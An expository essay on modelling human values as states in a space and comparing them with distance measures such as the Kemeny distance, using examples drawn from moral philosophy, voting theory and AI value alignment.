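# State spaces and distance measures for value systems

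## What does it mean to treat values as points in a space?

A person's values are the things they consider good, right or worth having, and how much weight they give each one relative to the others. Values change over a lifetime as people argue, read, raise children, lose a faith or notice that two of their convictions clash. Moral philosophers have long asked whether people who reflected long enough, and well enough, would end up with similar values.

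Nobody can run that experiment, but a more basic problem is that "similar" has no definite meaning in the question yet, and neither would "closer" or "settled". To claim that two people's values have moved closer together, we need a way to describe what each person values and a rule that gives the distance between any two descriptions. The standard mathematical approach is to treat the possible positions as points in a space and define a distance between them.

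A value state is a complete description, in some chosen format, of what a person or agent values at one time. The format might be a ranking of options from best to worst, a list of numbers showing how much each option is worth, or a list of the moral sentences the person accepts. The state space is the set of all value states that the format allows, and a trajectory is the sequence of value states that an agent passes through while reflecting. Even before a distance measure is chosen, the format determines which changes count as movement. If value states are rankings, for example, someone who comes to care far more about her first choice but keeps the same order stays at the same point in the space.

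### Where the question comes up

One proposal for designing artificial intelligence depends on whether values converge. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asked what goal programmers should give a machine far more intelligent than they are. He distrusted any short list of moral principles they might write down. He proposed instead that the machine work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up farther together. It should then act on the result "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges".

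A volition, in his sense, is what someone would want if they were better informed. Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond. The diamond is actually in box B, so his decision is box A but his volition is box B. Extrapolation stretches this simple case from one missing fact to years of imagined learning, argument and growth.

The machine's actions then depend on how much people's extrapolated wishes agree. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a reference page on a discussion forum, quotes Yudkowsky's clarification that "coherent" limits the machine to acting on the parts of those wishes that agree, and does not mean that the wishes will turn out to agree. If there are several attractors (end states towards which different starting points lead), the machine should keep acceptable courses open and not pick one itself. So if two engineers built the same machine but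 used different measures of agreement, one machine could act where the other held back.

The 2004 essay has no such measure, though it has several ingredients for one. Coherence is strong agreement between many extrapolated volitions, and it rises with the number of people who agree and the strength of their wishes. A weak, confused preference in 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one in 10%. Yudkowsky also uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. The distance is short if he would readily agree, medium if he would first need extended education, and long if he would find the wish incomprehensible. This distance always starts from one person's present decision, so it doesn't measure how far apart two people's extrapolated wishes are. Yudkowsky calls it ad hoc and expected to replace it. He also imagines the machine estimating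 that between 78% and 82% of the population would agree on a certain proposition, but an estimate for one proposition doesn't provide a way to compare two people who agree on forty propositions and disagree bitterly on the forty-first.

The word "converges" is also ambiguous. Yudkowsky explains it in terms of predictability, since humanity still has decisions to make that could lead the same people to different values. He uses a separate phrase, "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere", for agreement between people. The first idea compares possible futures from the same starting point, while the second compares different people. Both comparisons need a distance measure, and they may give different results.

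More recent writing requires finer gradations. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, Will MacAskill summarises an essay he wrote with Fin Moorhouse on how far future decision-makers will converge on accurate moral views that also motivate them. He also asks what groups with very different views could achieve through compromise and trade if convergence is only partial. Partial convergence could mean that most people agree completely and a minority not at all, or that everybody has moved somewhat closer to everybody else. The prospects for compromise could differ a good deal between these two cases.

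The same gap appears in an older debate about moral justification. Reflective equilibrium is a state in which a person's particular judgements and general principles fit together after mutual adjustment. John Rawls named the idea, and many philosophers hold that being in this state justifies a person's moral views. Suppose someone believes that a judge must not frame an innocent man to stop a riot, but that a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. She tries a principle that forbids killing one to save five. It fits the first judgement but clashes with the second, so she must give up either the principle or that judgement, and then look for the next clash.

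Critics have objected since the 1970s that this procedure need not bring people together. Two people who start from different judgements might each reach an equilibrium and still disagree as much as before. Some critics add that even one person could reach different equilibria, because she could have resolved the trolley clash either way. These are serious objections to a method of justification, but it is rarely clear how much disagreement would be too much. Critics complain of "different" or "radically different" results, and defenders reply that reflection can at least raise the degree of agreement. Claims about the degree of agreement can't be right or wrong without a scale to measure it, and so far only people simulating the process on computers have had to define one.

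### What makes something a distance

A metric is a rule that assigns a number d(x, y) to every pair of points x and y and meets four conditions. Distances between houses in a town illustrate these conditions.

1. The distance from a point to itself is zero. A house is no metres from itself.
2. The distance between two different points is greater than zero. Two different houses are always some metres apart.
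3. The distance is the same in both directions: d(x, y) = d(y, x). A tape measure gives one figure for the gap between the bakery and the station, whichever end it starts from. Cycling time fails this condition if there is a hill.
4. A detour never shortens the journey: d(x, z) is at most d(x, y) + d(y, z). The shortest way from home to work is no longer than the shortest way that passes the school. Air fares fail this condition, since a trip with a change of plane often costs less than a direct flight. Mathematicians call it the triangle inequality.

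The fourth condition implies that if Ana's and Ben's outlooks are both close to some compromise position, they cannot be far from each other. Yudkowsky's "distance" may well violate the third condition, symmetry, because a wiser future Fred could easily understand the present Fred while remaining incomprehensible to him.

These conditions are weak, so many rules satisfy them. In a city of square blocks, a shop three blocks east and four blocks north is five blocks away in a straight line and seven along the streets. Both ways of measuring distance are metrics. The discrete metric is a much cruder rule that also qualifies. It puts any two different points exactly 1 apart. (It meets the fourth condition because, if x and z differ, y must differ from at least one of them, so the route from x to z through y has a length of at least 1.) The conditions therefore allow an absurd view of moral disagreement,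 since the discrete metric, applied to values, would place a person who differs from her neighbour on one trifling matter as far from him as from a torturer.

A pseudometric is a distance measure without the second condition, so different points can be at distance zero. For example, the difference in price between houses is a pseudometric, because two different houses can sell for the same price.

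Pseudometrics suit values because a state space often contains several descriptions of the same outlook. Suppose a person's liking for tea, coffee and water is recorded as 2, 1 and 0 on one scale and as 20, 10 and 0 on another. If the size of the unit is arbitrary, the two lists express the same preferences. A pseudometric can set the distance between them to zero, whereas a metric must make it positive, so a change of scale would look like a change in values.

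Treating all descriptions at distance zero from one another as one point gives a metric again. The triangle inequality makes this safe. If x and x′ are at distance zero, then for any third point y, d(x, y) is at most d(x, x′) + d(x′, y), which equals d(x′, y). The same argument works with x and x′ exchanged, so the two descriptions are equally far from every other point and either can stand for the pair.

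The mathematics does not help decide which descriptions belong together, and that decision can involve disagreements about ethics itself. Derek Parfit argued in *On What Matters* that the best versions of Kantian ethics, consequentialism (which judges acts by their outcomes) and contractualism (which looks for principles that nobody could reasonably reject) agree about which acts are right and wrong. Baumann (2018), in *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination*, grants this for the sake of argument and examines the incompatible explanations that remain. A consequentialist still holds that an act is right because it brings about the best outcome, while a Kantian holds that it is right because its maxim could be a universal law.

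A distance computed from verdicts alone would therefore be zero between these theories, but one that also included explanations would be greater than zero. The verdict-based distance seems adequate for predicting how the three schools will vote. Baumann considers explanation central to moral theorising, and on that view this distance would omit most of what the schools disagree about. Even the verdict-based distance requires a list of acts to compare. Theories that agree about every act anyone ever performs could still disagree about merely possible acts, and Baumann notes that Parfit does not specify how far the agreement is supposed to extend.

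### Settling and narrowing

"Convergence" can mean either settling or narrowing. A trajectory settles when it approaches a fixed limit, meaning that for any margin, however small, the agent's value state eventually comes within that margin of the limit and stays there. Narrowing means that the distance between two agents' value states shrinks, whether or not either settles.

Suppose two people, Carla and Dev, each have a value state that is a single number from 0 to 1, the weight they give to liberty, with the remainder going to equality. The distance between them is the absolute difference between their numbers. Carla starts at 0.6 and each year moves half of the remaining way to 0.9, passing through 0.75, 0.825 and 0.8625. Dev starts at 0.4 and moves toward 0.1 in the same way, passing through 0.25, 0.175 and 0.1375. Both people's values settle, but the distance between them grows from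 0.2 to 0.5, 0.65 and 0.725, approaching 0.8.

Suppose instead that Carla alternates between 0.3 and 0.7 every year forever. Dev talks to her often and follows her, moving from 0.5 to 0.8, 0.35 and then 0.725. The gap between them halves each year, from 0.2 to 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025. It shrinks toward zero, but neither of them settles on a value.

If two trajectories settle on the same limit, the gap between them falls to zero, because once both are within some small margin of that limit, the triangle inequality puts them within twice that margin of each other. If they settle on different limits, the gap approaches the distance between those limits, which may be larger or smaller than the initial gap. The complaint against reflective equilibrium is best read as being about this second case. An equilibrium is by definition a resting place, so anyone who completes the method settles, but the critics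 also want the gap between people to narrow.

Whether someone has settled also depends on the distance, even when the sequence of numbers is the same. Carla's first trajectory approaches 0.9 but never reaches it. Under the discrete metric, she is therefore always exactly 1 away from 0.9 and never settles. Under a pseudometric that is zero whenever two people give more weight to the same value, and 1 otherwise, she is settled from the start, because liberty outweighs equality throughout.

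Whether someone's values converge also depends on the state space, because the limit has to be in it. Suppose a man's concern for family honour halves every year, so that it approaches zero. If the space allows only weights greater than zero, that limit is not a value state, and by the definition his values do not converge. Adding the missing point fixes this, but someone has to decide that a person can have no concern for honour at all.

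### Ana and Ben

Comparing real outlooks involves more than one number, and intuition is less helpful. Suppose Ana and Ben each rate four options, a, b, c and d, such as ways of spending a public fund. Each gives 1 to the option they consider best, 0 to the worst, and scores in between to the others. They do this once before a long period of reflection and once after.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
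| Ana before | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Ben before | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Ana after | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Ben after | 0.1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0 |

The only question here is whether the gap between Ana and Ben has narrowed, because two snapshots are too few to show whether either of them has settled. Before reflection, they ranked a, b and c in opposite orders, though each thought the other's favourite was nearly as good as their own. Afterwards, they disagreed only about the order of a and b, but each regarded the other's favourite as close to worthless. Both times, they gave identical numbers to two of the four options (b and d before, c and d after).

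## What could a value state be?

Ana's scores for b and c fell sharply between the two snapshots, but her ranking stayed a, b, c, d. So she moved a long way if her value state is a list of scores, but not at all if it is a ranking. The literature offers several other formats, each of which records some things about a person's values and discards others.

### Orderings

A strict ranking orders the options from best to worst without ties. Four options have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 strict rankings. Allowing ties raises the number to 75: 24 with no ties, 36 with three tiers (six possible tied pairs, each with six ways to order the tiers), 14 with two tiers, and one in which all four options tie. The space is finite but grows fast with the number of options. Ten options have 3,628,800 strict rankings and more than 102 million rankings when ties are allowed.

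Economists and voting theorists rely on rankings, partly because a ballot or a purchase reveals little more than an order. A ranking omits the strength of preferences and the reasons for them. It also cannot represent indecision, because it must place one option above the other or treat them as exactly equal. Someone choosing between two careers may be unwilling to say that either is better or that they are equal. An incomplete ordering leaves such a pair unranked.

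All of these formats amount to lists of sentences of the form "x is at least as good as y". Four options yield twelve such sentences, excluding comparisons of an option with itself, so there are 2¹² = 4,096 possible lists. A person who accepts both sentences about a pair regards the two options as tied, and one who accepts neither leaves a gap. Only 355 of the lists satisfy transitivity, the rule that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. Of those 355, 75 have no gaps, and 24 have neither gaps nor ties.

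### Utility functions

A utility function adds strength of preference, and its numbers are usually interpreted through gambles. Ana's 0.9 for b before reflection means that she was indifferent between getting b for certain and a lottery with a 90% chance of a, her favourite, and a 10% chance of d, the option she likes least. After reflection, a 10% chance of a was enough to match b, so she had become much more willing to give up b for a chance of a.

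The unit is arbitrary, as it was for the tea and coffee scores, and so is the zero. We can therefore set the score of Ana's best option to 1 and her worst to 0, which leaves the scores of her other two options free. Each can be any number between 0 and 1, so the space is a continuum.

Sorting the options by score turns any utility function into a ranking. The ranking doesn't determine the scores, because infinitely many sets of scores produce the order a, b, c, d.

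Much of the technical work on aligning artificial intelligence with human values uses this format. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that the common methods for learning what people want assume that a utility or reward function fits human preferences well. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), preference-based methods are still the dominant technical approach. A reward function, common in reinforcement learning, assigns a number to each step from one situation to the next and adds the numbers up, which makes it narrower than a utility function over whole histories. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that it can't easily express the desire to keep a promise unless the description of each later situation includes the fact that someone made the promise.

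### Weights on named values

A value state made up of weights on named values can be used to assess new options, whereas scores for four ways of spending a fund give no information about a fifth. Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, represent a person or a community by values such as fairness, each with a number for its importance. In their running example, the numbers range from −1, for outright opposition, to 1. Each value also needs a grounding, which is a rule for determining how well each option serves it.

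The need for groundings became clear during work on an app that people use to ask others in their social network for everyday help. A group of single mothers understood fairness as balanced give and take, where nobody keeps asking for help without offering any. That didn't suit a group supporting older people, who mostly ask for help and seldom volunteer. This group understood fairness as dividing the work evenly among the helpers. Both groups could give fairness the same weight and still want different rules.

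So weights determine nothing without a grounding. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply an option's score on each value by that value's weight and add the results. This gives a utility function, which ranks the options.

People can also have the same utility function but put different weights on their values. Suppose Elena and Farid each rank three dinners: lentils, chicken and beef. Elena cares only about greenhouse gas emissions, so she scores the dinners 1, 0.5 and 0. Farid cares only about the animals that die, and he thinks a cow has a richer mind than a chicken, so he gives the same scores. Their utility functions are identical, although all of her weight is on the climate and all of his is on animals. Anyone who accepted both sets of scores and split the weight between the two values, in any proportion, would also have that utility function.

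### Credences over moral theories

For someone who is unsure which moral view is right, a value state could be a set of credences, one for each moral theory they take seriously. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe Alice, who could spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows all this but doesn't know whether she must donate, because she is unsure how strong her duties to distant strangers are. If the credences must add up to 1, a value state covering three theories has two free numbers, however many options she has.

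Credences represent Alice's doubt, which a ranking leaves out, but credences alone don't rank her options. Suppose she could also buy a cheap meal and donate £10. She has a credence of 0.4 in a demanding theory and 0.6 in a theory on which people should put their own lives first. The numbers below measure how strongly each theory favours each option.

| | Donate £20 | Cheap meal, donate £10 | Restaurant |
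|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding theory (0.4) | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Own-life theory (0.6) | 0 | 7 | 10 |

If Alice follows the theory she finds more likely, the restaurant comes first and the full donation last. If she averages the numbers, weighted by her credences, the options get 4, 7 and 6, and the cheap meal comes first. MacAskill and colleagues defend this kind of averaging as the default and call it maximising expected choiceworthiness.

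But averaging also requires a way to convert one theory's units into another's. If each theory fixes its numbers only up to an arbitrary zero and unit, as a utility function does, the demanding theory's row could equally be 100, 70 and 0. The averages then become 40, 32.2 and 6, and the full donation ranks first. The same credences have now produced three different rankings. Some theories only rank the options, sometimes incompletely, so they provide no numbers to average.

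### Sets of accepted sentences

The most expressive format is a set of accepted moral sentences, which can include principles, verdicts on particular cases, and reasons. Philosophers usually describe reflective equilibrium in these terms. If a person can accept, reject or suspend judgement on each of ten sentences, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible positions, including any that are logically inconsistent.

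They can also record verdicts that fit no ranking. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, take an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a polite guest may take any slice of cake except the biggest. If the plate holds a big, a medium and a small slice, the medium one is permissible. If the big slice is gone, the medium one is now the biggest and isn't permissible. No ranking fits both verdicts, because the first rules out placing the small slice above the medium one and the second requires it. A ranking could fit if the medium slice were split into two options, "medium" and "biggest on offer". Dietrich and List object that if every option can occur in only one context, some ranking will fit any set of verdicts, so the ranking no longer explains anything.

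The drawback of representing values as sentences is that a sentence may not determine a choice. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) imagines an AI system that is instructed to be helpful and a student who asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers, refusing, and explaining the concepts without the answers could each count as helpful, so two people who accept the same sentence may rank these responses differently. The sentences also can't be inferred from a ranking alone, because people who accept quite different ones may rank the responses the same way.

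### What the word "state" demands

In physics and engineering, the state of a system is whatever one needs to know about it now to predict what it will do next, given what acts on it. A ball's state includes its velocity as well as its height, because a ball two metres up may be rising or falling.

Reflection also happens step by step, so it is reasonable to make the same demand of a value state. Let s be the present value state and e the argument or experience that comes next. There should be a rule F such that the next value state is F(s, e), which means that the same s and the same e always lead to the same result. (If chance plays a part, s and e should at least fix the probabilities.)

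A ranking doesn't meet this requirement. Elena and Farid both rank lentils above chicken and chicken above beef, and both know that one cow provides as much meat as many chickens. A friend convinces them both that if killing one animal is bad, killing many is worse, even when each has a simpler mind. Farid moves beef above chicken, but Elena keeps her ranking because she gives the animals no weight. No rule F can produce two different rankings from the same initial ranking and the same argument.

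Giving Elena and Farid different rules isn't enough, because a single rule might not work even for Farid. He may have ranked dinners by their emissions at twenty and by their effect on animals at thirty, and arrived at the same ranking both times. He would still have responded to the friend differently at each age.

Utility functions fail in the same way, since Elena's and Farid's scores were identical. Weights distinguish them but don't capture the change in Farid. All his weight was on animals before the conversation, and it still is. His view of how well each dinner serves that value has changed, so a state that tracks this change has to include his groundings.

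In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List (2012) model how an agent's ranking of options changes with the properties she attends to, which they call motivationally salient. Her "weighing relation", which orders combinations of properties, stays fixed. Their example uses four cakes, each either sweet or not and either healthy or not. The agent's weighing relation puts sweet and healthy together first, then healthy alone, then sweet alone, then neither. When she attends to both properties, she ranks the cakes in that order. When she attends only to health, the two healthy cakes tie for first and the two unhealthy ones tie for last.

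A second agent might dislike sweetness. While both agents attend only to health, their rankings are the same. Once both notice sweetness, the first prefers the sweet healthy cake to the plain healthy one, and the second prefers the plain one. In this model, the lasting feature of an agent is her weighing relation, and predicting her next ranking also requires a hypothesis about which situations make which properties salient. The model still makes testable predictions with these extra parts. For instance, if an agent can attend to at most three properties at once, her ranking can never have more than eight tiers, and her choices could prove that wrong.

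In standard rational choice theory, as Dietrich and List (2009) describe it in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, an agent's fundamental preferences are fixed, and her preferences over particular decisions change only when she gets new information. The trajectory of her values is therefore a single point, and only her beliefs move. This fits someone who stops buying a brand after reading about its factories, but it fits Farid badly because he already knew the facts about cows and chickens. Dietrich and List also object that learning by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, requires an agent to have given every relevant possibility some probability beforehand. An agent who learned only this way could never become aware of a consideration for the first time, which is a large part of what people mean by moral reflection.

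It isn't obvious how much the state must include to meet this demand. Two people with the same weights and groundings may still differ in patience, memory or trust in clever arguments, and so respond differently to the friend. Meeting the demand strictly would require describing the whole mind, which nobody knows how to do. A usable model has to include only some of what matters in the state and treat the rest as outside influence or chance.

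How much a value state leaves out affects claims about narrowing. If two people share a state that determines the next one, follow the same rule and meet the same arguments, they will continue to share a state. If they share only a ranking, their rankings may differ again after the next argument, as Elena's and Farid's did.

### The case against preference formats

Other critics argue that rankings and utility functions misdescribe values even at a single moment. One complaint is that they leave no room for options a person can't compare. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or emigrate to one with material security and no political freedom. She may be unable to rank the two, and it would be wrong to record a tie. If they were tied, slightly higher pay in the second country would make emigrating better, but she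 may well remain undecided.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* defines two things as incommensurable if they lack a common unit of measurement, and as incomparable if no positive value relation, such as "better than", holds between them. A person can judge one life better than another without being able to measure how much better. Incommensurability alone is therefore a problem for utility functions but not for rankings, while incomparability is a problem for both.

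The philosopher Ruth Chang argues for a further relation, parity, in which two things are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. Rabinowicz, in *Value Relations*, models parity with the set of all permissible orderings, meaning those a person could rationally have. One option is better than another if it ranks higher in every permissible ordering. Two options are on a par if the first ranks higher in some permissible orderings and the second ranks higher in others.

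A person's value state could then be the set of rankings that the person regards as defensible. Even if only the 24 strict rankings of four options are candidates, there are 16,777,215 possible nonempty sets. The comparisons on which all the rankings in a set agree form an incomplete ordering, but here too, different sets can produce the same ordering. For example, a person who regards only the ranking a, b, c, d and its reverse as defensible has no settled comparisons, and neither does a person who regards all 24 rankings as defensible.

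Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete, and they list several formats that can represent such preferences. One is a utility function that gives each option an interval instead of a single number. If staying in the democracy is worth 4 to 6 and emigrating is worth 5 to 7, the intervals overlap and the person prefers neither. A small raise might shift the second interval to 5.2 to 7.2, which still overlaps the first, so the person still prefers neither, whereas the same raise would break a tie between single numbers.

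Some gaps in a person's ranking exist only because the person hasn't thought enough, and reflection may fill them. Others may be essential, meaning that no amount of thought or information would fill them. If essential gaps exist, some people's reflection should end at an incomplete ordering. A space of complete rankings doesn't contain that ordering, so it would wrongly show these people as either unsettled or more decided than they are. Fixing this only requires a larger space, made up of either orderings that can be incomplete (355 for four options, compared with 75 complete ones) or sets of orderings.

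The objection that values are reasons is more serious, because enlarging the ordering doesn't answer it. Edelman and colleagues argue that preferences capture what a person chooses but not why. If someone puts her career above her relationships, the ordering is the same whether she is ambitious or has given in to social pressure. When one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another ranks them the other way, the rankings omit each side's arguments, so the dispute looks like a difference in taste. They add that a utility function could in principle encode justifications, but only with an impractically large state space.

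They also complain that preference models can't distinguish moral progress, such as the rejection of slavery, from arbitrary change. In a space of rankings, a society that comes to reject slavery and one that comes to accept it travel the same path in opposite directions. This is a serious fault if we want to know whether people are converging on better values. It matters less if we only want to know whether they are converging, since a distance isn't meant to show which end of the path is better. The missing reasons matter for both questions, because people's reasons affect what they will think after hearing another argument.

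Defenders of orderings can accept most of this. Rast's *Perspectival Disagreement* (2018) examines cases in which the size of a disagreement seems to depend on whose standpoint one takes. He concludes that they pose no fundamental threat to representing values as binary relations, which compare two options at a time, and recommends changing the measure of disagreement where necessary. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, despite their criticism, grant that reward and utility functions are useful because they are compact. A list of someone's preferences between all possible histories of the world would be more expressive, but it would be enormous and give little guidance in a new situation.

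A ranking is also useful for comparing people whose values come in different formats. Alice's credences and Farid's weights have no units in common, but once each person has a rule for turning them into an ordering, we can check whether the two would choose the same dinner. If two people rank the same options differently, their fuller value states must also differ in the scores, the groundings or the rule for handling doubt, though the difference may be tiny. However, identical rankings don't show that two people share anything else.

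## How far apart are two rankings?

Before reflection, Ana ranked the options a, b, c, d and Ben ranked them c, b, a, d. Afterwards, Ana's ranking was the same and Ben's was b, a, c, d. The crudest way to compare two rankings is a yes-or-no test, such as whether two people put the same option first, or whether they disagree about the order of any pair of options. Both before and after reflection, Ana and Ben have different favourites and disagree about at least one pair, so neither test can show whether their rankings have become closer.

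The Kemeny distance is more informative because it counts the pairs of options that two rankings order oppositely, plus half a point for each pair tied in only one of them. Ana and Ben ranked four options, which form six pairs. Before reflection, they disagreed about three pairs (a and b, a and c, b and c), and afterwards only about a and b. The distance fell from 3 to 1, or from half of the pairs to a sixth. Their rankings seem to have moved much closer, although the count ignores strength of preference.

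The same number is the fewest swaps of neighbours needed to turn one strict ranking into the other. Each swap changes the order of only one pair, so it takes at least one swap per disputed pair. No more are needed, because as long as the rankings differ, some neighbouring pair in the first is in the opposite order in the second, and swapping it leaves one fewer disputed pair. Ben's first ranking becomes Ana's in three swaps, passing through c, a, b, d and then a, c, b, d.

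Can and Storcken (2013), in *A re-characterization of the Kemeny distance*, trace the idea back to 1750 and list many other names for it, including the Kendall tau distance. They use Kemeny's original scale, which counts two points for each reversed pair and one for each pair tied in only one ranking. The figures here are half as large.

### Five conditions, one distance

In 1959 the mathematician John Kemeny proposed five conditions for a distance between rankings. His 1962 book with Laurie Snell contains the proof that only one distance meets all five.

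1. The distance is a metric.
2. Betweenness: if ranking Q lies between P and R, then the distance from P to R equals the distance from P to Q plus the distance from Q to R. Q lies between P and R if it orders every pair as one of them does, or ties a pair that they order oppositely.
3. Neutrality: renaming the options in the same way in both rankings leaves the distance unchanged.
4. Reducibility: if both rankings start with the same options in the same order, or end with them, deleting those options leaves the distance unchanged.
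5. Normalisation: the smallest distance between two different rankings is 1.

Betweenness strengthens the triangle inequality, because a detour through a ranking in between must not lengthen the journey either.

To see how the conditions single out one distance, take the rankings a, b, c and c, b, a, which disagree about every pair. Two routes of three swaps connect them:

- a, b, c → b, a, c → b, c, a → c, b, a (swaps at the top, the bottom and the top)
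- a, b, c → a, c, b → c, a, b → c, b, a (swaps at the bottom, the top and the bottom)

By neutrality, every swap of the top two items adds the same distance, t, and every swap of the bottom two adds the same distance, s. The two routes from a ranking of three items to its reverse therefore have lengths 2t + s and t + 2s. Every ranking on either route lies between the two ends, so betweenness requires both lengths to equal the full distance. Therefore 2t + s = t + 2s, and t = s. In a longer ranking, the same argument applies to any three neighbouring places, so every swap of neighbours adds the same distance. Since each swap on a shortest route reverses one pair that the two rankings order differently, the distance between two strict rankings must be the number of such pairs multiplied by a constant.

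A tie between a and b lies between the two ways of ordering them. Swapping the names a and b turns one order into the other and doesn't change the tie, so the tie is equally far from both, at half the distance of a reversal. Kemeny's distance is normalised so that the smallest possible step counts as 1. Because he allowed ties, that step is making or breaking one, and a reversal counts as 2.

The argument does not use reducibility, although Kemeny and Snell relied on it in almost every step of their own proof. Farnoud, Milenkovic and Touri (2012), in *A Novel Distance-Based Approach to Constrained Rank Aggregation*, showed that reducibility is redundant for strict rankings and conjectured that it is also redundant for rankings with ties. Can and Storcken proved the conjecture.

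They also checked that none of the other four conditions is redundant, by giving for each one a rule that is meant to break it and keep the rest. Doubling every disagreement that involves one chosen option breaks neutrality. The discrete metric, which puts any two different rankings 1 apart, breaks betweenness, and doubling the Kemeny distance breaks normalisation. To break the metric conditions, they charge 1 for making a tie between two options and 2 for breaking it, so the distance depends on the direction. (As printed, this last rule also charges 3 for a reversal one way and 2 the other way, which violates neutrality and betweenness as well. Charging 3 both ways repairs it.)

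Anyone who thinks that a dispute about the top of a list is more serious than one about the bottom has to reject betweenness or neutrality. Rejecting only reducibility, which lets us delete the options above a dispute without changing the distance, achieves nothing because the other four conditions imply it.

### Disputes at the top of the list

Aveni, Crippa and Principi (2024), in *On the Weighted Top-Difference Distance*, name two main shortcomings of the Kemeny distance: it ignores where in the ranking a swap occurs, and it treats all options alike. Most proposed fixes address the first shortcoming.

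Kemeny distance counts a swap of two adjacent items the same wherever it occurs in a ranking. Farnoud and colleagues illustrate this with a list of the world's best cities to live in, which began Melbourne, Vienna, Vancouver, Toronto, Calgary. Swapping Melbourne and Vienna changes the winner, while swapping Toronto and Calgary is hard to notice, but each altered list is at distance 1 from the original.

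Their solution is to weaken betweenness. Whenever two rankings disagree about more than one pair, there must be at least one ranking between them through which the distances add up, but this need not hold for every ranking in between. They also let a swap cost nothing, so the result may be only a pseudometric. They prove that the distances meeting these weaker conditions, together with neutrality, are exactly those that set a charge for a swap at each position and then take the cheapest series of swaps. In their example the charge is 1 at the top and falls by a tenth with each place. The Melbourne swap then costs 1 and the Toronto swap costs 0.9³, or about 0.73. (The paper prints 0.66, which is the charge one place further down.)

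With these weights, the two routes from a, b, c to c, b, a no longer have the same length. The one that starts at the top has length 1 + 0.9 + 1 = 2.9 and the other has length 0.9 + 1 + 0.9 = 2.8, so the distance is the shorter length, 2.8. Before reflection, Ana and Ben both ranked d last, so they were 2.8 apart. After reflection, they are 1 apart.

The conditions don't determine what the charges should be, and 0.9 is only an illustration. Baldiga and Green (2010), in *Choice-based Measures of Conflict in Preferences*, derive charges from the choices people face. Their distance is the probability that two people would choose differently from a randomly drawn menu if each took the option on it that they rank highest. Four options allow eleven menus of two or more options. Suppose all eleven are equally likely. Before reflection, Ana and Ben agreed only about the three menus that paired d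 with one other option, so their distance was 8/11. Afterwards they disagree only about the four menus that contain both a and b, so the distance is 4/11.

Swapping two neighbours changes the choice from a menu only if the menu contains both of them and nothing ranked higher. With four options, a swap at the top therefore affects four menus, a swap in the middle affects two, and a swap at the bottom affects one. The imbalance grows quickly with the number of options. With ten, a swap at the top affects 256 of the 1,013 menus, and a swap at the bottom still affects one.

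This also explains why betweenness fails here. One route from a, b, c to c, b, a starts by swapping the top two options, and the choice from the full menu changes twice along it, from a to b and then from b to c. On the other route, which starts by swapping the bottom two, that choice changes only once, from a to c. Kemeny's betweenness condition counts both routes as direct, which makes sense only if larger menus don't matter.

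If every menu is a pair, and all pairs are equally likely, Baldiga and Green's distance is the Kemeny distance as a share of all pairs. If all the options are always available, only the favourite matters, and Ana and Ben are at distance 1 both before and after reflection. So the distance between members of a council dividing a public fund could depend on whether its officers shortlist two proposals or put all four to the vote. The decreasing weights used by Farnoud and colleagues can also be read as assumptions about how often each size of menu occurs. For four options, weights of 1, 0.9 and 0.81 correspond to about 93% of choices being between two options, 7% between three and 0.2% between all four.

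Who is closer to whom also depends on the measure. Suppose Gita ranks the options a, c, d, b. She shares Ana's favourite but puts Ana's second choice last. Ben after reflection is at Kemeny distance 1 from Ana, and Gita is at distance 2, so Ben is closer. If we instead compare choices from menus, with all menus equally likely, Gita is closer, because she and Ana choose differently from three menus, while Ben and Ana choose differently from four.

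The menu-based distance has a clear meaning, which is an advantage over penalties picked by hand. It suits questions about whether people could accept each other's decisions, but seems less suitable for measuring moral disagreement itself, because two people can disagree deeply about options that will never appear on the same menu.

Giving extra weight to the top of a ranking can also be a mistake. *Perspectival Disagreement* imagines politicians responding to a country that is secretly building nuclear weapons. Their options are sanctions, diplomatic pressure, a threat of military intervention and air strikes without warning. Even if they all rank the two peaceful options first, the order of the last two may matter more than the order of the first two, because more lives depend on it. The article concludes that importance sometimes has to be specified separately from rank. Many moral convictions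 are about what to put last, and a measure that gives little weight to the bottom of a ranking will mostly miss them.

### How far each option moves

Spearman's footrule adds up how many places each option moves between the two rankings. Before reflection, Ana ranked a first and c third, Ben ranked c first and a third, and they agreed on the places of b and d, so the footrule was 2 + 2 = 4. Afterwards, a and b each differed by one place, so the footrule was 2. The largest possible value for four options is 8, so the footrule fell from a half to a quarter of its maximum, while the Kemeny distance fell from a half to a sixth of its own.

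The footrule is a metric and treats all options alike, so by Kemeny's theorem it must violate betweenness. Rankings that differ by one swap of neighbours are 2 apart, and turning a, b, c into c, b, a takes three such swaps. Betweenness would therefore require a distance of 6, but the footrule gives 4. The first swap moves b out of the middle, where both rankings place it, and a later one moves it back. The footrule compares only each option's starting and finishing places, so it leaves out these two moves. It suits someone who cares how far each option has risen or fallen, but not which options it passed.

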